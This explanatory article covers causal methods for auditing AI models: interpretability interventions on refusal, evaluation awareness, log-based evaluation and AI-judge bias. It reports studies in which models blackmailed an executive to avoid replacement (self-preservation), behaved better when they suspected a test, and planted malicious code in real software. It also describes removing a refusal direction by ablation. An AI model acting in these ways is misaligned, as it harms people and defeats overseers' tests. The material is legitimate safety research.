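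Inspecting training data is a poor substitute for training a model on it and testing the result. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training material but each induce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86%, which makes it useful for screening datasets but not a replacement for the experiment.

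Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and left it out when training Opus 4.8. Comparing the two released models could not have shown that the dataset was the cause, because they also differ in other ways. Showing this would require two training runs that differ only in whether they include the dataset.

### Why behaviour may not reveal the objective

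Developers often train models with a reward function, a rule that scores each output. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to identify the objective a model has learned from this training by inferring a reward function that would explain its outputs. But many reward functions can explain the same outputs. If every polite answer in the data also avoids swear words, a reward for politeness and a reward for avoiding swear words fit equally well. The two rewards would score a threat in formal language differently, but the data contain no such case.

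Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, study this problem with pairs of outputs. For each prompt, one output comes from a baseline model and the other from a version that developers have trained to be less toxic. Each output o becomes a list of numbers φ(o), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(o). The probability that the trained model's output o⁺ is preferable to the baseline's output o⁻ is then

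P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

where α is a fixed constant. The formula depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Suppose there is a direction v in which no pair in the data differs, so that v·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)] = 0 for every pair. The weights θ and θ + v then assign the same probability to every observation, and no amount of similar data can decide between them. They may still rank new outputs differently.

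Bou and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over possible sets of weights rather than choosing one set. The distribution starts broad and narrows over five rounds of data. When it is wide, an auditor can tell that many objectives remain plausible and see which outputs those objectives score differently.

To see whether this matters, the researchers trained new models on the average reward from each round. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. This model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken-off text. With rewards from later rounds, the text stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

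The researchers could make that last comparison because they had chosen the true reward, a toxicity classifier. An auditor of a commercial model would usually have no known reward to compare against. The distribution also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. If the model's real objective has some other form, more data can narrow the distribution around a wrong answer.

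## Does changing a model's internal states show what caused its behaviour?

When several explanations fit a model's outputs equally well, researchers can examine the computation that produced them. A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through dozens of layers, each of which uses them to compute an update and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the running total that each layer updates is the residual stream.

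Anyone who has the model's weights can record its activations, or change them partway through the computation and let the rest run as normal. Developers do not choose what the activations mean, because training sets the weights that produce them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the activations do. Joshi and colleagues argue that the field's questions are causal, and their refusal example shows how strong a claim each method can support.

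### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. To build one for refusal, a team runs the model on many prompts, notes which ones it refuses, and saves the activations h at one layer. The simplest probe is the difference between two averages:

v = (average h on refused prompts) − (average h on accepted prompts)

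The probe scores a new prompt by v·h, which is high when the prompt's activations resemble those of refused prompts. If the score predicts refusal on new prompts, P(refusal | h) differs from P(refusal), and the team can say that refusal is decodable from this layer.

This is only an association, and the prompt's topic could confound it. Refused prompts mention weapons and drugs more often. An earlier layer could pass information about the topic to the layer under study and, by a separate route, to the part of the network that produces refusals.

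Ablation removes something from the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. If v has length 1, the team can remove that direction by computing

h′ = h − (v·h)v

which leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. Suppose the model refused 95% of a set of harmful prompts before the ablation and 20% after it. Removing the direction then lowers refusal on those prompts. The team should also check that the model still writes sensible text, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse anything. If refusal had stayed at 95%, the model might still use v, since other parts of the network could carry the same information.

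Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A team might take two prompts that differ by a few words, one harmful and one harmless, and save the activations from the harmful run. It then runs the harmless prompt, replaces the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones, and lets the run continue. If the model now refuses, the copied activations were sufficient to cause a refusal in that context. Copying from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether the activations it replaces were necessary, in which case the refusal disappears. Joshi and colleagues favour doing both, because activations can be sufficient to cause a refusal without being necessary for it.

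Steering adds a vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that v can come from a probe, which makes steering a causal test of what the probe found. If refusals become more common as α rises, the team has found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. It is a further claim that the model itself uses v when it refuses an ordinary request. Supporting that claim would take evidence that the effect carries over to new kinds of prompts and that v changes little besides refusal.

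| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether these activations affect refusal |
| Ablation | Removing the direction changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether the model was damaged, and whether other prompts would show the same effect |
| Patching | The copied activations can change refusal in the tested contexts | Whether other parts of the network can do the same |
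| Steering | Adding the vector gives some control over refusal | Whether the model uses this direction when nobody adds anything |

The interventions in the table concern average effects over many prompts. Rerunning a single jailbreak with altered activations can show that the change would have caused a refusal in that run, but not that the same change would stop other jailbreaks.

### Why a successful intervention can point to the wrong mechanism

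A network may have more than one route to the same behaviour. If two components can each trigger refusal, patching either one will produce it, and a team that tests only one may wrongly describe it as the only refusal mechanism. An intervention can also activate a route that the model never normally uses.

A small invented network shows how this can happen. One of its layers has two activations, a and b. Activation a is +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, but no later layer reads it. Activation b is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but the model would refuse if b reached 1. Other parts of the network produce the model's actual refusals.

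Now suppose a team patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The harmful run has activations (1, 0) and the harmless run has (−1, 0). Patching gives the harmless run the harmful run's value along v:

h′ = (−1, 0) + [1/√2 − (−1/√2)] × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Activation b is now 1, so the model refuses a harmless request. The team has found a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts and causes refusal when patched. Yet the model does not use this direction to refuse ordinary prompts, because a has no effect on anything and b never varies on those prompts. No real prompt produces the patched activations (0, 1). Patching a and b separately would have exposed the problem, since neither patch changes the output.

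Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of illusion in real language models in 2024. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, treat it as a historical lesson. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had used patching to identify a circuit, a set of connected components, that the small model GPT-2 used to work out which person in a sentence received something. Wang's team did not state the assumptions this required, such as that patching did not activate parallel routes. Makelov's result shows that this assumption can fail, but it doesn't refute the circuit, because Wang's team patched whole components instead of single directions.

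Even without a dormant route, many different vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, the change in a refusal score is roughly

α(v·g)

where g lists how much the score rises per unit increase in each activation. Any two vectors with the same value of v·g change the score equally. In a model with 5,000 activations at each position, v could therefore differ in 4,999 independent ways without changing the result. A successful steering experiment shows that v is not at right angles to g, but this says little about what else v contains.

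Breaking activations into named features does not remove this ambiguity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Lin and Liu describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, so an explanation that uses these features depends partly on dictionary size.

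### The dispute over stating assumptions

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of the assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without saying what would make that inference valid. Two people reviewed a second sample of 30 papers and found no section on identification assumptions in those either. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 used a measure of success in this way, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the two reviewers.

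The second sample is weak evidence about the missing sections, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would rarely show whether a paper had a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers in the first sample deliberately, and only one person coded them. The audit shows that prominent papers omit these statements, but not how common the omission is. In a larger pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence.

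Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule under which a paper states in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, names its strategy for identifying the cause, lists its assumptions, tests or stresses at least one of them, and explains how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the refusal experiment, a team would state its assumption that patching does not activate a dormant route. It could test this by patching the parts of the direction separately, and it would withdraw its claim about the model's normal mechanism if the parts worked only in combination.

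Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach that judges interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, if adding a refusal vector stops jailbreaks, a developer may not need to know whether the vector matches a real variable inside the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would not hold elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

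The pragmatic approach is reasonable when a developer can keep measuring the outcome under the conditions of use. For example, a team that steers a model to refuse more can count refusals every week. The approach is much less helpful for finding out how a model behaves when it does not detect a test, because the model may detect any check the team runs.

### Blackmail and the belief that a scenario is real

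Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. If a model behaves well because of this recognition, test results overstate how well the model would behave without it.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) compared runs by whether the model said its situation was real or an evaluation. Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Its instructions included a notice to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model concluded that the scenario was real in 21.4% and an evaluation in 64.8%, and reached no conclusion in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

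The gap is large, but the experimenters didn't control what the model concluded, so a confounder may explain the gap. All the runs used the same scenario, so the confounder can't be a difference between prompts, but it could come from the randomness in how the model picks its words. The model might begin its reasoning as a loyal company agent in some runs and by warily considering the ethics in others. Either opening could influence both whether it concludes that it is being tested and whether it resorts to blackmail.

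Suppose that runs that begin in role lead to blackmail 60% of the time and wary runs 5% of the time, whatever the model concludes about testing. Suppose also that 90% of the runs it calls real began in role, compared with 3% of those it calls an evaluation. The blackmail rates would be

Called real: 0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 5% = 54.5%

Called an evaluation: 0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 5% = 6.65%

These invented numbers nearly reproduce Anthropic's result, even though the model's conclusion has no effect in this example. The confounder has to be very closely tied to the conclusion to produce such a large gap, so part of the gap Anthropic found may well be causal. The influence could also run the other way, because a model already heading towards a refusal might call the scenario a test to give itself a reason to refuse. Anthropic cautions that its interpretation is uncertain, since a model's stated reasoning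 may not reflect the process behind its actions.

Anthropic's figures also allow an experimental comparison between runs with and without the notice. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on whether the scenario also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's. With it, the overall rate must lie between 16% and 30%, depending on how often the model blackmailed in the runs where it reached no conclusion. So the notice probably reduced blackmail a great deal. But it both raised the possibility of a test and told the model to deliberate before acting, and either could have caused the reduction.

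### How often current models suspect a test

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the reasoning text for statements about testing. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, call the resulting rates a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

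UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. But stated awareness has not fallen in every new model. Anthropic reports that it was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't state. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. These readouts are observations, so they can show that awareness was present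 when the model made the choice, but it takes an intervention to show whether the model would have chosen differently without it. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Detecting unspoken awareness is difficult. To obtain cases with a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of responses under an ordinary version of the system prompt and in 94% when the prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. The researchers tried ten probes and two newer families of interpretability methods, but none could reliably predict the sign from earlier activations.

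These methods were built on the original model, so the training may have moved the relevant signals to places the methods didn't cover. The sign is also an imperfect label, because in agentic misalignment scenarios it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the prompt said the interaction was an evaluation. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any probe claimed to measure whether a model privately recognises a test.

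### Steering a model's awareness of testing

Steering seems to provide the experiment that correlational evaluation lacks. For example, an evaluator can find a vector for evaluation awareness, subtract it during a safety test, and check whether the model behaves worse.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such vectors from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six open models, the difference between the resulting activations helped to distinguish benchmark questions from real conversations. At the best layer, a probe based on this difference would rank a randomly chosen benchmark question and real conversation correctly more than 70% of the time. But the probe hardly predicted whether a model would mention testing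 on a given prompt. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

The researchers then steered four of the models towards evaluation. A judge scored the outputs for signs of awareness from 0 (none) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). Steering raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. So the vector affected what the models wrote about testing, even though the corresponding probe score predicted it poorly. Steering towards deployment didn't consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero. Strong steering also caused damage, and Qwen3-32B gave empty responses at some settings.

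That experiment measured talk about testing rather than safe behaviour. Results for behaviour vary. Donnelly and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem in which steering test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions across models. Other researchers edited the models' written reasoning instead of their activations. In one experiment, adding or removing statements about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. In another, editing the reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. A single correction for evaluation awareness would therefore not suit every model.

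According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, when Anthropic suppressed directions associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour increased, especially cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic later repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors, and deception rose more than it had in earlier models. These results are worrying because the models behaved worse when the intervention reduced whatever the vectors represent. Attributing the change to evaluation awareness also requires knowing how intervening on other vectors would have affected behaviour.

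### What control vectors can rule out

Pushing a model's activations in any direction may disrupt its behaviour, so researchers compare the effect of the vector they are studying with the effects of control vectors. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that the choice of control matters a great deal when testing a vector for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Using the open model Qwen3-14B, they adjusted the strength of each vector until all of them disturbed the model's word probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. Vectors of equal length could have disturbed these probabilities by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others.

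The vector of interest raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on a log-odds scale. The table compares this vector with three sets of 320 control vectors. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between a control and the vector of interest. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Control vectors | Spread of similarity (standard deviation) | Effect that 95% of controls stayed below | Controls that beat the vector of interest |
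|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main patterns in the activations | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Same recipe as the vector of interest, with the labels in each pair swapped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given vector. If a vector has a larger effect than random directions used as controls, this shows that the effect is larger than a typical disturbance would produce, but not that the vector represents the intended concept. A vector for a related concept might also have a larger effect than the controls.

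Swapping labels at random gives a more demanding control, but it can produce vectors that are too similar to the one being tested. A quarter of these control vectors had a similarity to the tested vector above 0.5, and all four that outperformed it had a similarity above 0.8. Those four were nearly copies of the tested vector, so their success is weak evidence about whether its effect is specific to sycophancy. Luo and colleagues recommend that researchers report how similar their controls are to the tested vector.

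A useful control for evaluation awareness would use the same method with a different contrast. The phrases "real user" and "AI evaluator" differ in whether a test is under way, but they also distinguish a person from a machine, and an evaluator may sound more expert. Vectors built from pairs that vary these other features without mentioning testing would measure how much of the effect those features account for.

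Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs normally and in 9% when an evaluator subtracts the awareness vector. If well-chosen controls average 6%, then 4 of the 7 additional percentage points could come from disturbing the model or from changing features other than awareness. The remaining 3 points are better evidence that awareness was restraining the model. But if the controls range from 3% to 10%, even those 3 points could easily be due to chance.

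### From a steered test to deployment

The claim that a model behaved well because it recognised a test is a claim about a particular difference. With Y = 1 for bad behaviour, it is

P(Y = 1 | do(no recognition)) − P(Y = 1)

on the test scenarios. A steering experiment measures

P(Y = 1 | do(h := h − αv)) − P(Y = 1)

The two are equal if subtracting αv removes recognition in every run and has no other effect on behaviour. If the vector also encodes general caution, subtracting it could make the model behave worse even if recognising the test had no influence. If the vector misses unspoken recognition, that remaining recognition may keep the model behaving well under steering. Finding no change in behaviour is therefore weak reassurance, particularly because current methods detect unspoken recognition poorly.

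Researchers can check steering on a model whose response to testing they already know. Donnelly and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained to write Python type hints, which label kinds of data, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced the type hints, as it should have, so steering can counteract a response to testing in at least one case. But the researchers had trained the model to treat a fictional evaluation company as a sign of a test, and a response that a model develops by itself may be harder to find.

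Another approach is to make the test more realistic instead of changing the activations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. They built a simulated version of the coding tool Claude Code and compared it with the basic version of Petri, an open-source tool for simulating test scenarios. The models mentioned the possibility of a test less often in the more realistic simulation. When asked, most of them couldn't distinguish simulated sessions from real ones on ordinary coding tasks, and the best was 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

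The models still sometimes suspected a test in the sabotage scenarios. Averaged across all scenarios, the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any model. Since most cases contained no mention of a test, stated suspicion can't have been the only thing preventing sabotage. Unstated suspicion could still have contributed, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

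Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from an unrealistic environment from suspicion that comes from the task. A fake-looking file or an oddly convenient tool makes a test different from deployment, so the suspicion it causes makes the results less informative. But a request to change another model's values might make a deployed model just as suspicious. In that case, steering the model to remove its suspicion during the test would make the test less like deployment.

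Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are in a simulation. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

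In the blackmail scenario, calling the situation a test was associated with better behaviour, but here the model attacked while believing that nobody was real. That belief may have removed a restraint, or the model may have made it up to excuse something it was going to do anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scenario as simulated.

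## Can causes be recovered from logs when no experiment was run?

Evaluators cannot always rerun a system with one thing changed, because the old model may be gone or the outcome may depend on what users did last month. They then have only a log, which Frauen and colleagues say can be misleading for three reasons: the system's own past rules determined its actions, only some outputs were labeled, and the labels may come from a biased judge, often another language model.

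The same three variables, a context X, a treatment A and an outcome Y, can describe very different logs. For example, preference rankings are based on logs from websites where people compare answers from two models and say which is better.

| Log | Context | Treatment | Outcome | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The query | The model that handled it | Success, or a rating minus cost | Harder queries go to larger models |
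| Preference ranking | The prompt | The models under comparison | The annotator's choice | Some pairs of models rarely meet, and annotators may skip long or difficult answers |
| Agent trace | The request and everything that has happened since | The next action, such as a search | Whether the task succeeds | Earlier actions change the situations in which the agent chooses later ones |

Agent traces are the hardest of these logs to analyse. Suppose an agent searches for documents and then decides whether to call a second tool. The quality of the documents affects both that decision and the final result, so it confounds the effect of the second tool. It also mediates the effect of the search, so an analyst who wants to estimate both effects can't simply adjust for document quality in both estimates.

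### Weighting the router's log

In the router example, the adjustment formula gave a success rate of 77.5% for the large model if it handled every query. Inverse-probability weighting gets the same answer from the router's probabilities. The large model received 20% of the easy queries and 80% of the hard ones, so each easy query it handled counts as 1/0.2 = 5 easy queries, and each hard one as 1/0.8 = 1.25 hard queries.

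Large model: (190/0.2 + 480/0.8) / 2,000 = 1,550 / 2,000 = 77.5%

Small model: (720/0.8 + 80/0.2) / 2,000 = 1,300 / 2,000 = 65%

For a log of n queries, the general formula is

P(Y(a) = 1) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i 1[A_i = a] × Y_i / p(a | X_i)

where 1[A_i = a] equals 1 if query i went to model a and 0 otherwise, and p(a | X_i) is the probability that the router would send such a query to model a. Using a log from one policy to estimate how another would perform is called off-policy evaluation. Here the new policy is "always use model a".

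A developer who controls the router can record these probabilities. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate them from the log, and the estimate is only as good as the log's record of the information the router used.

The same weights can correct for selective labelling. Suppose a hospital's reviewers check all 100 discharge letters that drew a complaint and a random 10% of the other 900. They find that 40 of the 100 letters with complaints are good, as are 81 of the 90 without. The raw rate of good letters is 121 of 190, or 64%. Counting each of those 90 letters ten times gives 40 + 810 = 850 good letters in 1,000, or 85%.

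Small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If a model had a 1% chance of receiving some kind of query, each such query counts a hundred times, and a few of them can determine the result. The problem is worse for agents because the probabilities of successive actions multiply. An agent that chooses between two equally likely actions at each of ten steps has a 1 in 1,024 chance of following any particular sequence. Analysts often cap extreme weights, as Tsiourvas and colleagues do, which makes the estimate more stable but reintroduces some bias.

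### Doubly robust estimates and double machine learning

Weighting goes wrong if the probabilities are wrong. The main alternative is to predict each model's success from the features of the query, which goes wrong if the predictions are. A doubly robust estimate uses both. For each query x, Tsiourvas and colleagues calculate

Ŷ_x(a) = r̂_a(x) + 1[A = a] × (Y − r̂_a(x)) / p̂(a | x)

where r̂_a(x) is the predicted success of model a and p̂(a | x) is the estimated probability that the router chose it. The second term uses the queries that model a did handle to correct the predictions. Averaging Ŷ_x(a) over all queries estimates how model a would do if it handled everything.

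The router example shows how this protects against a wrong prediction. Suppose an analyst predicts that the large model solves 80% of all queries, easy or hard. Of the queries it received, it actually solved 190 easy ones rather than the predicted 160, and 480 hard ones rather than the predicted 640. With the right probabilities, the correction is (30/0.2 − 160/0.8) / 2,000 = −2.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 77.5%.

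| Predicted success of the large model | Estimated chance of receiving the query | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 80% for every query | Right: 20% if easy, 80% if hard | 77.5% |
| Right: 95% if easy, 60% if hard | Wrong: 50% for every query | 77.5% |
| Wrong: 80% for every query | Wrong: 50% for every query | 67% |

With both parts wrong in this way, the estimate is just the large model's misleading raw rate.

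In a real log the context is an entire prompt or conversation, so analysts use flexible machine learning to estimate both the predictions and the weights. Both will then be somewhat wrong, and a flexible model can also memorise the data it learned from, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. Double machine learning addresses the first problem with formulas like the one above, in which the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If the predictions are off by at most 10 percentage points and the weights by at most 10%, the bias is at most 1 point. It addresses the second with cross-fitting, which splits the log into, say, five parts and analyses each part with models trained on the other four.

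Weighting removes the bias caused by recorded differences between queries. Doubly robust estimation tolerates a mistake in one of its two parts, and double machine learning keeps the margins of error valid when flexible models supply those parts. None of these methods can correct for something the router responded to that the log omits.

Tsiourvas and colleagues tested how much adjustment matters with a dataset of 44,241 prompts that 13 models had all answered. They simulated a log by keeping one model's answer per prompt, favouring models that were accurate on that prompt, and then trained new routers on it. When cost didn't matter, a router trained without correcting for this selection scored 66.9. One that used a simple adjustment, fitting a separate prediction model for each language model, scored 83.3, and one trained on every model's answers scored 86.0. Training on the doubly robust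 estimates in the same way scored 83.5, so the simple adjustment achieved most of the gain. Adjustment may work less well on real logs, particularly if some models almost never receive certain queries.

The more sophisticated methods matter more for stating uncertainty. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) applied double machine learning to model rankings. One of their scores is the average probability that people prefer a model to each of its rivals. On synthetic data with known true scores, the 95% intervals for this score contained the true value in 94% to 97% of runs. Intervals from the same machine learning predictions, but without double machine learning's correction, contained it in 15% to 20%. For scores based on the Bradley-Terry model, which popular leaderboards use, the corrected intervals contained the true value less often,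 in 85% to 90% of runs.

On real comparisons of 20 models from the website Chatbot Arena, the corrected and uncorrected methods gave fairly similar scores, but the uncorrected intervals had almost no width. A buyer who relied on those intervals would have treated tiny differences between models as established. The corrected intervals still depend on the assumption that whether an annotator gives a rating depends only on recorded information, and they can become unstable when some pairs of models are rarely compared.

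### When the treatment is a whole text

A router chooses among a few models, so its log contains many examples of each choice. If a developer instead wants to know how a new prompt or a newly trained model would have performed, the treatment is the entire response. The weight for a logged response is then the probability that the new system would write it, divided by the probability that the old one would.

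These probabilities shrink quickly with length. Suppose the old system is 5% less likely than the new one to choose each token of a typical new response. For a 200-token response, the old system's probability is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1/28,500, of the new system's. The log will therefore contain hardly any responses like the new system's.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 4,961 prompts with five systems, using GPT-5's scores as the truth. Weighting the log ranked pairs of systems correctly 47% of the time, about the same as chance. They had already adjusted the weights to keep a few responses from dominating, and a standard check on the weights showed no problem. Weighting failed because the log had poor coverage. For systems that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were typical of what the new system would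 write.

They had much more success generating new responses to the same prompts and scoring them with a cheap judge calibrated on a small sample of GPT-5's scores. This ordered the pairs correctly 94% of the time on average, and adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimate did not improve on that. Rerunning the prompts is therefore usually better than reweighting the log when the outcome is a score for the text. It doesn't help when the outcome is what a user did after reading the text, because no user has acted on the new responses.

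### Correcting a judge that favours long answers

AI judges can score thousands of answers cheaply, but they may reward the wrong things. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that on one set of medical questions, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. This estimate compares answers to the same question scored by the same judge, and adjusts for which model wrote them. It is still an association, since longer answers may contain more useful information.

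*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content by experiment. Five language models judged 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so they should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, though with 50 pairs that may be chance. In another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges usually chose the complete one. A standard length penalty would therefore overcorrect some judges and undercorrect others.

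A safer approach is to measure the judge's error on a sample that people have also labelled:

corrected score = (judge's average on all answers) − (judge's average − human average on the labelled answers)

Suppose a judge approves 72% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 400 of these, and the judge's approval rate on those 400 is 5 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67. This is the doubly robust formula again, except that the judge supplies the predictions and random selection for labelling replaces the router's choice.

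The correction makes the margin of error larger but more accurate. The judge's 72% has a margin of only 0.9 points either way, even though it is 5 points too high. If the judge and the human raters disagree on 16% of answers, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 4 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.6 points, so this judge adds little precision. With disagreement on only 6% of answers, the margin would fall to about 2.5 points.

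### What the labelled sample must satisfy

The labelled answers must represent all the answers the judge scored. They can be a random sample, or a sample with known selection probabilities and matching weights. The raters must also represent the people whose opinion matters, and they must rate the outcome of interest. For example, doctors' ratings of a letter's readability cannot correct a judge's score for medical accuracy.

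*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) deals with samples that fail the first two requirements, for example because the raters are younger than the system's users or tend to skip sensitive material. It weights the human ratings towards the target population and combines them with ratings from an LLM judge that imitates people with particular characteristics.

In tests with simulated sampling bias, the method's 95% intervals contained the true average rating in 93% of trials on one dataset of conversations and 86% on another. The intervals from a standard correction that assumes a representative sample did so in 0% and 1%. GPT-5 supplied the ratings in the first dataset in place of people, so the second is the more realistic test. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations.

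Evaluators who compare several models may be tempted to label one model's answers and apply the correction to all of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that allows this under an assumption about the judge that it calls "mild and realistic". As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains, the assumption is that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on which model wrote it. The correction is

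true accuracy = (judge's approval rate + specificity − 1) / J

Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. J is specificity plus the share of right answers that the judge accepts, minus 1. A perfect judge therefore has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0.

Fiedler tested the correction on two models that answered biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Using one calibration for both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49), because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. A method with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval narrowly excluded the true difference. When a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, evaluators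 need a better judge or more human labels.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling a few outputs from every new system to check whether the existing calibration still fits. Their calibration worked for three variants of the original system but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, which it overrated by 0.31. They could detect this failure only because they had labels for that system.

### Does adjusting for length remove a bias or part of a real effect?

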